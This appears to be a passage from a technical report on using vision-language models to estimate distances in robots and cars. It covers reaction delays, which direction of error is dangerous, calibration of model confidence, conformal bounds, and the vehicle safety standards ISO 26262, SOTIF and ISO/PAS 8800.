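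A one-second delay is a realistic, or even optimistic, assumption for present systems. The control loop of *SafeHumanoid* took up to 1.4 seconds, and Li and colleagues report that heavier model-based monitors run only about once a second, too slowly for fast-moving collisions. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can detect unsafe actions by household robots, measured an average delay of 3.10 seconds for a system that combines a fast model with a larger one, and cites 6.25 seconds for a conventional design. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 8 and 16 metres during these two delays, distances longer than most rooms.

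Prediction can win back some of this time. The faster system in *HomeSafe-Bench* tended to react early, by 2.39 seconds on average, which offsets part of its delay. Farooq and colleagues express the requirement as a time. A warning has to come at least

T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

before the scene becomes unsafe. They also count a warning that comes too early as an error, since a robot that stops long before there is any danger does not get its work done.

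The delay in these formulas has to be close to the worst case. An average of 1 second is little use if one answer in a hundred takes 4 seconds because a server is busy. Stopping time can vary too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so the paper uses the longest time measured. It also notes that ISO 13855 sets a higher approach speed, 2.0 m/s, for a reaching hand or arm.

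### A car at 50 km/h

In a vehicle, an error in the distance estimate can matter about as much as the delay. In another illustrative case, a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), its system reacts in 0.5 seconds, and it brakes at 7 m/s². It covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and another v²/(2a) = 13.8 metres while braking, so it needs 20.7 metres to stop.

Suppose the system triggers braking when the reported distance to a stationary obstacle falls to 20.7 metres, but the model overstates the distance by 25%. The obstacle is really 16.6 metres away. After the reaction time, 9.6 metres remain for braking that needs 13.8, so the car is short by 4.1 metres. Its speed on impact is

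v = √(2 × 7 × 4.1) ≈ 7.6 m/s

or about 27 km/h.

If the model overstates the distance by only 10%, the car has 1.9 metres too little room to stop and still hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so the impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, and reducing the error lowers it less than one might expect. Even if 10% is a good result on a distance benchmark, an engineer would have to accept that collision or have the car brake earlier.

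If the model overstates distance by 25%, the car has to react at a reported distance of 25.9 metres to stop in time, or 34.6 metres if the system takes 1 second to react instead of 0.5. A 25% allowance would not reliably have been enough for GPT-5.5, because most of its single-image estimates in driving scenes had larger errors.

The example assumes full braking from the start, so the car cannot brake any harder if the estimate proves wrong. A car that plans to brake gently, at 3 m/s², would react at a reported distance of 39.1 metres. With the same 25% error, the obstacle is really 31.3 metres away. The car can still stop in time if a later estimate or another sensor reveals the error and the car switches to full braking within about 1.6 seconds of starting to brake.

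### Dangerous and harmless directions

In both examples, only an overestimate leads to a collision. Other actions reverse the direction or make both directions a problem.

| Action | What the model estimates | Dangerous error | Result of the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for a person or obstacle | Distance ahead | Too long | An unnecessary stop |
| Entering a gap | Width of the gap | Too wide | A detour |
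| Carrying a load through a doorway | Width of the load | Too narrow | A detour |
| Reaching for a cup | Distance to the cup | Too long: the gripper pushes the cup over | The gripper closes in front of the cup |

Suppose a robot needs a gap of at least 0.8 metres to pass safely. If the model may overestimate widths by up to 25%, the robot should enter only when the estimated width is at least 1.0 metre. It will then avoid some gaps that are wide enough.

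A one-sided margin like this doesn't work for the cup, because the estimate can be neither too high nor too low. If the gripper must close within 2 centimetres of the cup's centre and the cup is 0.6 metres away, the tolerance is about 3%. This is much stricter than the requirement for avoiding a person, although the likely harm is only a spilled drink. If the cup holds boiling water and stands next to someone's hand, the tolerance stays the same, but the robot has to meet it far more reliably.

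A correction that is safe for one action can be unsafe for another. The model's tendency to underestimate adds margin when the robot has to stop for a person, but removes it when the model judges the width of a load. If the model underestimates the load and the doorway by the same percentage, the errors largely cancel, but a designer would need evidence that the percentages match.

Underestimating distance also causes problems. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a controller using the standard speed limit averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that could also swerve around a person completed 994 laps, though it strayed far from the planned path. Unnecessary stops can also be unsafe. DGUV warns that people who often enter a monitored zone by accident have an incentive to tamper with the safeguard. On a road, braking hard for an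 obstacle that is still far away can cause a rear-end collision.

### Why average error is the wrong requirement

A model that always overestimates the distance to a person by 0.1 metres has a mean absolute error of 0.1 metres. So does a model that is exactly right 99 times out of 100 and overestimates by 10 metres the remaining time. A designer can make the first model safe by adding 0.1 metres to the separation distance. The second will eventually estimate that a person 1 metre away is 11 metres away, and no practical margin is large enough to cover that error.

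Averages also hide the conditions in which a system fails. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical warehouse robot that succeeds in 96% of its runs overall, but in only 78% when the light is low and a shelf blocks part of the view. Those conditions make up 5% of the runs, so they hardly affect the overall rate. They recommend setting a threshold for the worst safety-critical condition, 90% in this example, and holding back the robot until it is shown to meet that threshold. For distance estimates, such a condition might be a person crouching or partly hidden behind a machine, since a model that relies on typical body sizes could misjudge the distance in either case.

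A low rate of large errors is less reassuring when a machine makes many estimates. At one estimate per second, a model that overstates distance by more than its allowance once in 10,000 estimates will do so about every 2.8 hours. Most of these errors may cause no harm because the person is far away. But the errors will probably cluster, because successive images look alike. A model that misjudges the distance to a crouching worker in one image may well do so again in the next, so the robot cannot rely on the next estimate to correct the last.

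For the robot arm above, a usable requirement could therefore read: "For any person within 3.43 metres, the reported distance must not exceed the true distance by more than 25%, and the answer must arrive within 1 second of the image, in every lighting condition and posture the workplace allows." It would also need a limit on how often the system may break this rule, which depends on how severe the injury could be and on what else would stop the arm. Underestimates would have a separate, looser limit, set by how many unnecessary stops the factory can accept.

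## Can the model report how uncertain its estimate is?

A VLM can state a confidence with each distance estimate, but in tests so far, that confidence has been a poor predictor of the actual error. Engineers can instead measure the model's errors on cases where the true distance is known and use them to add a margin to new estimates. This method has a mathematical guarantee that holds only on average, and only while new cases resemble the measured ones.

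### What a controller needs

The robot arm has to stop when the worker's hand is closer than 0.5 metres. If the model reports only an estimate of 0.6 metres, the hand could still be closer than that limit. Adding "fairly sure" does not help, because a control program cannot compare those words with a threshold. It can use a bound, such as "at least 0.52 metres, with 99.9% coverage". Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the reported interval, so here the hand is closer than 0.52 metres in at most one case in 1,000.

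A lower bound on the distance to the hand is enough because only an overestimate is dangerous. The program needs an upper bound on the width of a load, and both bounds on the distance to a cup it is reaching for.

Each distance estimate needs its own lower bound, because a hand in plain view and a hand half hidden behind a box require different margins. The bound also has to be tight, because a robot arm that relied on "at least 0 metres" would never move, even though that bound is always true.

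A model should sometimes report "unknown" instead of a distance. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) defines a calibrated system as one that reaches the coverage it states and declines to give a value when the evidence falls below a set threshold. All three authors are at a company that promotes a rival type of model, so their wider case against language models needs some caution, but the definition suits a robot well. A control program can respond to "unknown" as if a hand were inside the stopping distance. It cannot do that with a guess, such as those Claude Opus 5.5 gave in *Seeking in Space* for objects it had never seen.

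### Asking the model

The easiest way to get an uncertainty from the model is to ask for one, but the reply is generated text, like the distance estimate itself. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models' stated confidence intervals with FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimation questions. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover the state of Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten. The researchers asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for intervals that should contain the true answer 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time. The 99% intervals contained it only about 65% of the time, and asking for a higher level of confidence hardly changed how often the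 intervals contained the answer.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each attempt a model uses only part of its probability distribution over possible answers. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even an interval covering all of it will contain the true value only about 65% of the time. This hypothesis would explain the flat coverage.

FermiEval contains no images, and the models tested on it are small and now old. We cannot infer from its results how a current VLM would do on distances in a room, where plausible answers span a few metres rather than many powers of ten.

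Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested VLMs, mostly on visual mathematics. They had the open model Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason about it, give an answer and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Then they swapped the description, the reasoning or the answer for a different version and checked whether the confidence changed. It barely changed in about 40% of comparisons when they swapped the description, in 58% to 72% when they swapped the answer, and in only 18% to 23% when they swapped the reasoning. If the same held for distances, a model might often give about the same confidence to "0.6 metres" as to "1.6 metres".

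The model's confidence barely changed when its reasoning contained a phrase expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these cases, it moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training the same model to state better confidences cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.43 to 0.12 over ten benchmarks, but the confidence still depended little on the image description. Swapping that description left the confidence nearly unchanged in 82% to 90% of comparisons. On eight of the ten benchmarks, hiding the model's reasoning from it raised its stated confidence. The models in these experiments had 4 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

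*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, shows that a confidence score can be well calibrated while ignoring the answer. The researchers simulated an estimator that bases its confidence only on how hard each question is. Its calibration error is 0.01, close to perfect, although it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question equal confidence. They also tested ten real methods on 11 language models answering text questions, and most of the methods barely distinguished between answers with different meanings.

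An estimator of that kind could still help a robot a little. It might report low confidence in dim rooms, so the robot could slow down there. But it would not show that a particular estimate of 0.6 should have been 0.45.

### Reading the probabilities of the digits

Before a language model writes each piece of text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Suppose a model is estimating the distance to a person's hand in metres and, after writing "0.", gives 50% to the digit 6, 30% to 5, 15% to 4 and 5% to 3. If we take these probabilities at face value, there is a 95% chance that the hand is at least 0.4 metres away.

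Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to its possible answers. The table shows how often these intervals contained the true value, compared with the intervals the model stated when asked.

| Coverage requested | Stated intervals | Intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The improvement is large, but at the 99% level the intervals still missed ten times as often as they should have.

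Token probabilities also apply to pieces of text rather than distances, so the model divides its probability for a single distance among "0.6 m", "0.60 m" and "60 cm". Epstein and colleagues argue that a model becomes more certain once its own reasoning is in its context. If that reasoning assumed an average-sized hand, the model may be almost certain of "0.6" by the time it writes the answer.

Many developers cannot get these probabilities. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 VLMs, and the only commercial ones that supplied them were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini.

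*SpatialCORE* (2026) applies the idea more narrowly, to the boxes its VLM draws around the objects it is reasoning about. It uses the uncertainty in the digits of each box's coordinates as a measure of confidence during training. This could help detect when a model has not found the hand, but not when it has found the hand and misjudged its size.

### Asking more than once

Another option is to ask the same question ten times and see how far the answers spread. Each answer can be written as

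ŷᵢ = y + b + eᵢ

where y is the true distance, b an error that all the answers share, and eᵢ an error that changes from one answer to the next. The spread shows how large the changing errors are. It contains no information about b, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves the spread as it was.

Suppose a hand is 0.45 metres away and the model, asked ten times about the same image, gives answers between 0.58 and 0.62 metres. The answers agree closely, but each is about 0.15 metres too long because the model assumed an average-sized hand every time. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* that a single image does not determine the overall scale of a scene, so asking again about the same image cannot reveal it.

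A new viewpoint may not expose the shared error, since Bhat and Yamasaki found models whose estimates were consistent across camera positions but wrong. A second model may not help either. Kim and Huang (2026) report in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* that estimates from two depth networks of different designs agreed more with each other than either set did with lidar.

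Marigold, a depth model, can produce many different depth maps from one image, but their spread can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 90% intervals built from ten samples per image. Depending on the dataset, these intervals contained the true value for only 17% to 41% of pixels.

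If the model's answers vary widely, such as ten answers ranging from 0.4 to 1.5 metres, the program has good reason to record "unknown" and stop the arm. Close agreement among the answers is not an equally good reason to keep the arm moving.

### Uncertainty from depth models

A specialised depth model that supplies the distance may also supply an uncertainty for each pixel. Deng and colleagues tested seven 3D reconstruction models on 13 datasets. Pixels with higher uncertainty tended to have larger errors, but the uncertainties were too small by a factor of 2.4 in the median case, and the shortfall was usually worst where the models were most confident. UniDepth v2, which predicts its own error directly, gave predicted errors 3 to 34 times the real ones, so a robot using them would stop far more often than necessary.

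Kim and Huang found a similar problem in KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. The errors of a network called MonoProb were nearly twice its stated uncertainty overall and more than three times in the nearest range, where a vehicle has the least room to correct a mistake. Multiplying every uncertainty by one constant cannot fix this, because a constant large enough for near objects is too large for those at middle distances. Kim and Huang retrained the network to predict where its estimates would differ from a second network's, then rescaled the result using pairs of stereo images. In the nearest range, the ratio of error to stated uncertainty fell to 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. The improvement across distances was smaller on other networks.

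The difficulty of reporting uncertainty is partly a training problem, and researchers are making progress on it. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a September 2026 survey, still lists calibrated uncertainty as a direction for future work, along with an "unknown" label for areas such as the sky. It also describes running several copies of a model and comparing their estimates as impractical for the largest models.

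### Calibration from outside

Split conformal prediction turns errors measured on known cases into a bound for new ones. It treats the model as a black box, so it works even if the model's own confidence is worthless. For the distance to a hand, it could go as follows:

1. Collect n cases that played no part in training the model, and measure the true distance y in each with a reference instrument.
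2. Get the model's estimate ŷ for each case and compute the ratio r = ŷ / y. An estimate of 0.6 metres for a hand at 0.45 metres gives 1.33.
3. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, and compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Take the kth smallest ratio and call it q.
6. For each new estimate ŷ, report that the true distance is at least ŷ / q.

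The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new case comes from the same source as the others. Its ratio is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ordering, so the chance that it lands among the lowest k is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

The table shows the result for 99 calibration cases, with illustrative ratios, when the model reports 0.6 metres.

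| Coverage | k | q | Bound on the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 1.30 | at least 0.46 m |
| 95% | 95 | 1.50 | at least 0.40 m |
| 99% | 99 | 2.40 | at least 0.25 m |
| 99.9% | 100 | none | at least 0 m |

The bound is below 0.5 metres at each of these levels, so the arm would stop. It would keep moving only if the reported distance were at least 0.65 metres at 90% coverage, or at least 1.20 metres at 99%.

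Large errors in the calibration cases produce a loose bound, so the method cannot make a poor model useful. Azad and colleagues saw this with multiple-choice questions, where a conformal method returns a set of options instead of an interval. At a target of 90% coverage on their hardest dataset, GPT-4o mini's sets contained about eight options on average. More accurate models tended to produce smaller sets, so better distance estimates should allow tighter bounds.

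In the simple version above, every estimate gets the same percentage margin. An engineer can also start with an interval that varies with the image and use the calibration cases to work out how much to widen it. Epstein and colleagues did this with the intervals their models produced, and coverage at the 99% level rose from about 65% to about 99%. A model's own uncertainty can therefore be useful even when its size is wrong, as long as it is larger for harder images.

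### How many cases it takes

In the last row of the table, the method needs the 100th smallest of 99 ratios, which does not exist. A usable bound requires k to be no larger than n, so

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For 99.9% coverage, α is 0.001 and the minimum is 999 cases. For 99.9999% coverage, the minimum is 999,999. With fewer than the minimum, the standard procedure sets q to infinity, and the bound on the distance becomes zero.

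Frequent estimates help justify these levels. At one estimate per second, a bound with 99.9% coverage could fail about every 17 minutes, and one with 99.9999% coverage about every 12 days. But if each case took a minute to stage and measure, collecting a million cases would take nearly two years of continuous work.

With the minimum of 999 cases, q is the largest ratio in the set, so one faulty measurement can determine the margin for every future estimate. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn, and about 37% of sets of this size would give a real coverage below 99.9%. To be 99% sure of at least 99.9% coverage, the engineer would need about 4,600 cases.

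*CPNav* (2026), a navigation system in which a VLM scores a robot's possible moves, addresses this problem by using a stricter threshold than the basic formula requires. It aims for 99% confidence that the threshold will achieve the promised coverage. Its calibration set has 500 simulated episodes, so even the basic formula could support at most 99.8% coverage.

### When new cases differ

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have occurred in any order with equal probability. Random samples from one workplace, with the same camera and model, come close to meeting this condition. A longer lens, a dark winter morning or a new version of the model breaks it. If a supplier updates a model that runs on the supplier's servers, the old calibration no longer applies, even though nothing on the robot has changed.

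Images from the same video can be too similar to count as separate cases. One minute at 30 images per second gives 1,800 images, but if they all show one worker in one posture, they amount to little more than one case. *CPNav* avoids this problem by treating a whole episode as a single case and scoring it by its worst step. For the robot arm, an engineer could record only the largest ratio from each approach of a hand. The resulting bound would cover the entire approach, but collecting a million cases would require recording a million approaches.

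Even with perfect exchangeability, the coverage is an average over all cases. A model that calculates distance using a height of 1.75 metres for every person will place a child of 1.10 metres 59% too far away. If 2% of the people near a delivery robot are children, and the bound always holds for adults but fails for half of the children, the overall coverage is still 99%. Failures in darkness or at long range can also have little effect on the average if those conditions are rare in the calibration set.

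Deng and colleagues corrected models' uncertainties on depth data for each dataset. The corrected intervals covered 90% of errors over the dataset as a whole, but in the median case, only a third of scenes had coverage within five percentage points of 90%. A robot works in one scene at a time, so the average over many scenes may not apply to the one it is in.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. Three age groups, three levels of light and three ranges of distance make 27 combinations, so 99.9% coverage in each would require at least 27,000 cases. The system would also have to recognise which group applies. If the model mistakes a nearby child for a distant adult, the program may apply the adult margin to the child.

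### A conformal monitor for driving

No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input from a finite number of cases without further assumptions. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that checks a car's planned path before the car follows it. To try to get closer to coverage for every input, the monitor gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current scene.

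The VLM receives a camera image with the path drawn on it and a question about whether the path is safe. A small classifier then estimates the probability of a collision from the network's internal state rather than from the model's written answer. Software compares that state with those from earlier scenes and sets a threshold based mainly on the most similar ones. Safe and unsafe paths have separate thresholds because unsafe examples are rarer and would otherwise have little influence. Finally, the software corrects each threshold using a second set of calibration cases.

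The researchers tested two open VLMs in the CARLA driving simulator, counting a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. They aimed to flag 90% of unsafe paths. The test set had 15,321 images, of which 2,489 showed unsafe paths.

| Model and method | Unsafe paths flagged | False alarms on safe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
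| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, direct answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration brought a nearly useless monitor close to its target. But the calibrated Qwen monitor still missed about 260 unsafe images and raised an alarm on more than 6,600 safe ones.

The guarantee does not strictly apply to this test. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the images are correlated because they come from continuous video, and that the test scenarios differ from those used for calibration. The second calibration set has 5,606 images, but all the data come from 30 scenarios, so there are far fewer independent cases than images. The results also depend on settings that control how the software measures similarity.

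Weighting similar scenes helped here. Without it, the monitor flagged only 77.5% of unsafe paths with Qwen and 80.5% with Cosmos, though it raised fewer false alarms. Other work has found little benefit. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same gap from the target coverage with and without such weighting. Deng and colleagues tried four refinements, and none brought more scenes close to 90% coverage. They conclude that scenes that look alike to the model don't necessarily have similar errors.

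### Distances and standards

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how often intervals around a VLM's distance estimates contain the true distance. Marques and colleagues' monitor classifies paths as safe or unsafe, and Azad and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) is closer to the topic. It uses a separate object detector and simple geometry to predict whether a VLM is right about relations such as "left", "above" and "near". However, it does not cover distances in metres, and it tested two older models, BLIP-2 and CLIP.

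A first study would need little new data, because the distance questions in *Seeking in Space* already have measured answers. If the study used one case per scene to keep the cases roughly independent, the paper's 72 scenes could support a bound with at most 98.6% coverage.

Standards bodies have begun to work on uncertainty in AI more generally. In March 2024, the German standards institute DIN published *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (DIN SPEC 92005), a free specification that describes methods for quantifying uncertainty and includes requirements and recommendations.

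ISO/IEC is preparing an international counterpart, TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. It entered the work programme on 6 August 2024, and there is no sign of a published edition as of early December 2026. A joint ISO/IEC working group on functional safety and AI systems is responsible for it. According to an outline from BSI, the British standards body, it will define terms, describe methods and their uses, and set out guidance and requirements in clause 7.

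## What do ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 require in a vehicle?

These standards require a carmaker to work out how a wrong distance estimate could injure someone, reduce that risk and support the result with evidence. None of them sets a maximum error for the estimate. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Governments have begun to write binding rules for automated driving, but China's do not take effect until July 2027, and the UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026.

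### One collision, two causes

Suppose a driverless car relies on a VLM to estimate the distance to people ahead. It travels at 50 km/h and needs 20.7 metres to stop, as in the earlier example. It brakes when the reported distance falls to 25.9 metres, which allows for estimates up to 25% too high.

A child steps into the road. As in the earlier delivery robot example, the model bases its distance estimate on an adult's height, so the estimate is 59% too high. When the estimate is 25.9 metres, the child is only 16.3 metres away, and the car hits the child at about 28 km/h.

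The same collision could happen with a perfect model. If a software bug makes the program reuse an image that is 0.7 seconds old, the car has travelled 9.6 metres since the camera took it. The model's estimate of 25.9 metres is correct for the old image, but the child is now 16.3 metres away.

ISO 26262 covers the bug, and SOTIF covers the model's mistake about the child's height. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

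### Grading the hazard under ISO 26262

Engineers using ISO 26262 start with the whole vehicle. They list hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, such as braking too late for a pedestrian, and rate each one on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe the scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
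- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, such as driving past pedestrians, not the probability of the malfunction itself. A carmaker therefore can't lower the rating by showing that its model is rarely wrong.

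The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the level in a table, but when each rating is at least 1, adding the three gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "QM", for quality management, which means that the carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

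For the child in the road, an analyst would probably choose S3, because the collision could kill, and E4, because cars often drive near pedestrians. The result then depends on whether a driver could prevent the collision. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Vehicle | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | C3 | D |
| Car that steers itself while a driver watches | C2 | C |
| Car with an alert driver steering and ready to brake | C1 | B |

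The same model making the same error can therefore be subject to very different requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, expect some systems to move to higher levels as automation leaves drivers less able to step in.

Under ISO 26262, engineers assign an ASIL to each safety goal, such as "the car must not brake too late for a pedestrian", and the components needed to meet that goal inherit it. They can also divide a requirement between components that are sufficiently independent. Two components developed to ASIL B can jointly satisfy an ASIL D requirement, or one can meet the full ASIL D requirement while the other stays at QM. If a radar system meets ASIL D and can stop the car by itself, the VLM may not need an ASIL.

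### Why a pretrained model fits badly

An ASIL determines how rigorously a company has to develop and check its software. A good test score on the finished product does not replace that work. The software requirements are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which was reviewed in 2024 and is still current. Document Center's *ISO-26262-6* lists the main steps from the 2011 edition, in which engineers specify the software's safety requirements, design its architecture and individual units, test the units separately and together, and verify the result against the requirements.

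This works well for the part of the program that compares distances. An engineer can write the requirement "brake if the reported distance is 25.9 metres or less", find the line of code that makes the comparison, and test it with 25.8 and 26.0. But the VLM's estimate of the child's distance depends on billions of numbers set during training. No single line of code determines it, and nobody chose any of those numbers to meet a requirement about children.

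The usual test coverage metrics don't help much either. They measure how much of the code ran during testing, but a single image can make nearly all of a typical neural network's code run, because the network does the same multiplications whatever the camera sees. A test with one adult in daylight could achieve almost complete code coverage without revealing how the model handles children.

A company that trains its own distance model can record its requirements, data and design decisions, but a carmaker that buys a general-purpose VLM may have no such record. The supplier trained the model for many tasks, probably without a safety requirement for distance, and may not disclose the training data.

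Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains some routes for using existing components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft of the next edition, covers the qualification of software components and the "proven in use" argument, as does the 2018 edition. To qualify a component, engineers have to show that it meets its specification, so the carmaker would first have to write a specification for the model's distance estimates. It would then be difficult to show that the model meets it for every kind of pedestrian.

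The proven-in-use argument relies on field experience. For ASIL D, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven one hour a day, would need 33 years to reach that total. Since the argument applies to an unchanged product, a new version of the model could restart the count.

Even a complete development record would not show whether the model judges the child's distance well. ISO states in the draft that the standard "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well electrical and electronic systems perform when they work as designed.

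### SOTIF: harm when nothing has broken

ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, deals with that gap. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the entry for the planned second edition, defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The standard applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings obtained from complex sensors and algorithms. This includes emergency braking and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. A VLM that estimates the distance to pedestrians falls within that scope.

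An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until there is a triggering condition, which is something in the driving situation that makes the system behave dangerously. In the example, the insufficiency is the model's reliance on adult height, and the triggering condition is a short pedestrian. Other triggers could include a crouching adult, legs hidden behind a parked car, or a replacement camera with a longer lens.

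SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The table applies these areas to the pedestrian.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An adult in plain view, whose distance the model estimates well | An unusual costume that nobody tested but that has no effect on the estimate |
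| **Hazardous** | A child, after tests have revealed the 59% error | The same child, before anyone has tested with children |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can deal with a known hazard by retraining the model, adding a sensor or restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is designed to work in. They first have to find unknown hazards by analysing the system and testing it in many scenarios. This may be harder with a VLM than with a stereo camera, because nobody chose the cues that a VLM relies on. Engineers can make the unknown hazardous area small, but testing cannot prove that it is empty.

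The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which could include a driver looking away because the system has always braked in time.

### A recall with no broken part

In May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). The pole stood at road level, with no kerb around it. In June, Waymo recalled 672 driverless cars. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", and the map did not include the hard edge of the road. Waymo updated the software and the map.

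The car hit the pole because its software gave too little weight to hitting one, not because a sensor or computer had failed. This fits SOTIF's idea of an insufficient specification. The triggering condition was a pole standing where the map showed nothing to keep the car away from it.

The classification is debatable. If Waymo's own specification required a high damage score for poles and a programmer entered a low one, that would be a software fault under ISO 26262. The classification is even less clear for a trained model, because there may be no written rule that the model failed to follow. US recall law does not depend on the classification, since an unreasonable safety risk can be a defect either way.

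The Waymo case shows that detecting an object is not enough if a later step mishandles the information. A VLM that correctly identifies a child but misjudges the distance would create the same kind of problem. The Waymo case did not involve a wrong distance estimate, however, and Waymo's cars measure distance with lidar.

### How much risk may remain

A carmaker cannot remove every hazardous scenario, so SOTIF requires it to define how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for setting that limit. GAMAB, known by its French initials, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

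These principles can lead to different decisions. A car that prevents many collisions with adults but causes a few more with children could have a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, the carmaker would still have to prevent the additional collisions with children if it could do so at a reasonable cost.

The next step is to turn the principle into a number that tests can check. Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. To show with 95% confidence that a car meets this target, the carmaker would need

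−ln(0.05) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million kilometres

of representative driving without a single event. A hundred cars averaging 30 km/h would take about six weeks of continuous driving.

Carmakers can also set targets for particular scenarios. Suppose someone steps out in front of the car once every 1,000 kilometres. To stay within one collision per million kilometres, the car may fail in at most one of every 1,000 such encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If 2% of the people are children, only about 60 of those encounters would involve a child, so a separate target for children would require many more encounters.

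A hazard can require assessment under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) even when it needs no ASIL under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software mistakenly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the feature there. Their ISO 26262 analysis rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the safety goal is QM. But because severity and controllability are both above zero, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. A VLM that needs no ASIL because a radar system backs it up would need the same assessment.

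### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, was the first ISO document devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to those standards.

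ISO/PAS 8800 applies whenever an AI system can foreseeably be assigned a safety requirement, even if the system is used only as a safety mechanism. It therefore covers a VLM that detects pedestrians and can block the planner's decisions, as well as a VLM that drives the car.

The document uses the term "output insufficiency" for an AI output that is not good enough for its purpose, such as the 25.9 metres reported for the child at 16.3 metres. ISO's catalogue entry lists output insufficiencies alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of risk. This distinction is useful because engineers can analyse a wrong distance estimate as a source of risk even when the software ran correctly.

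#### From a safety goal to a requirement on the model

The AI safety lifecycle begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle places on the AI system. Engineers refine these into testable requirements, select a design, prepare the data, train the model, and then verify and validate it. They analyse errors and return to earlier steps where necessary. After release, they monitor the system, and any change leads to a new assessment.

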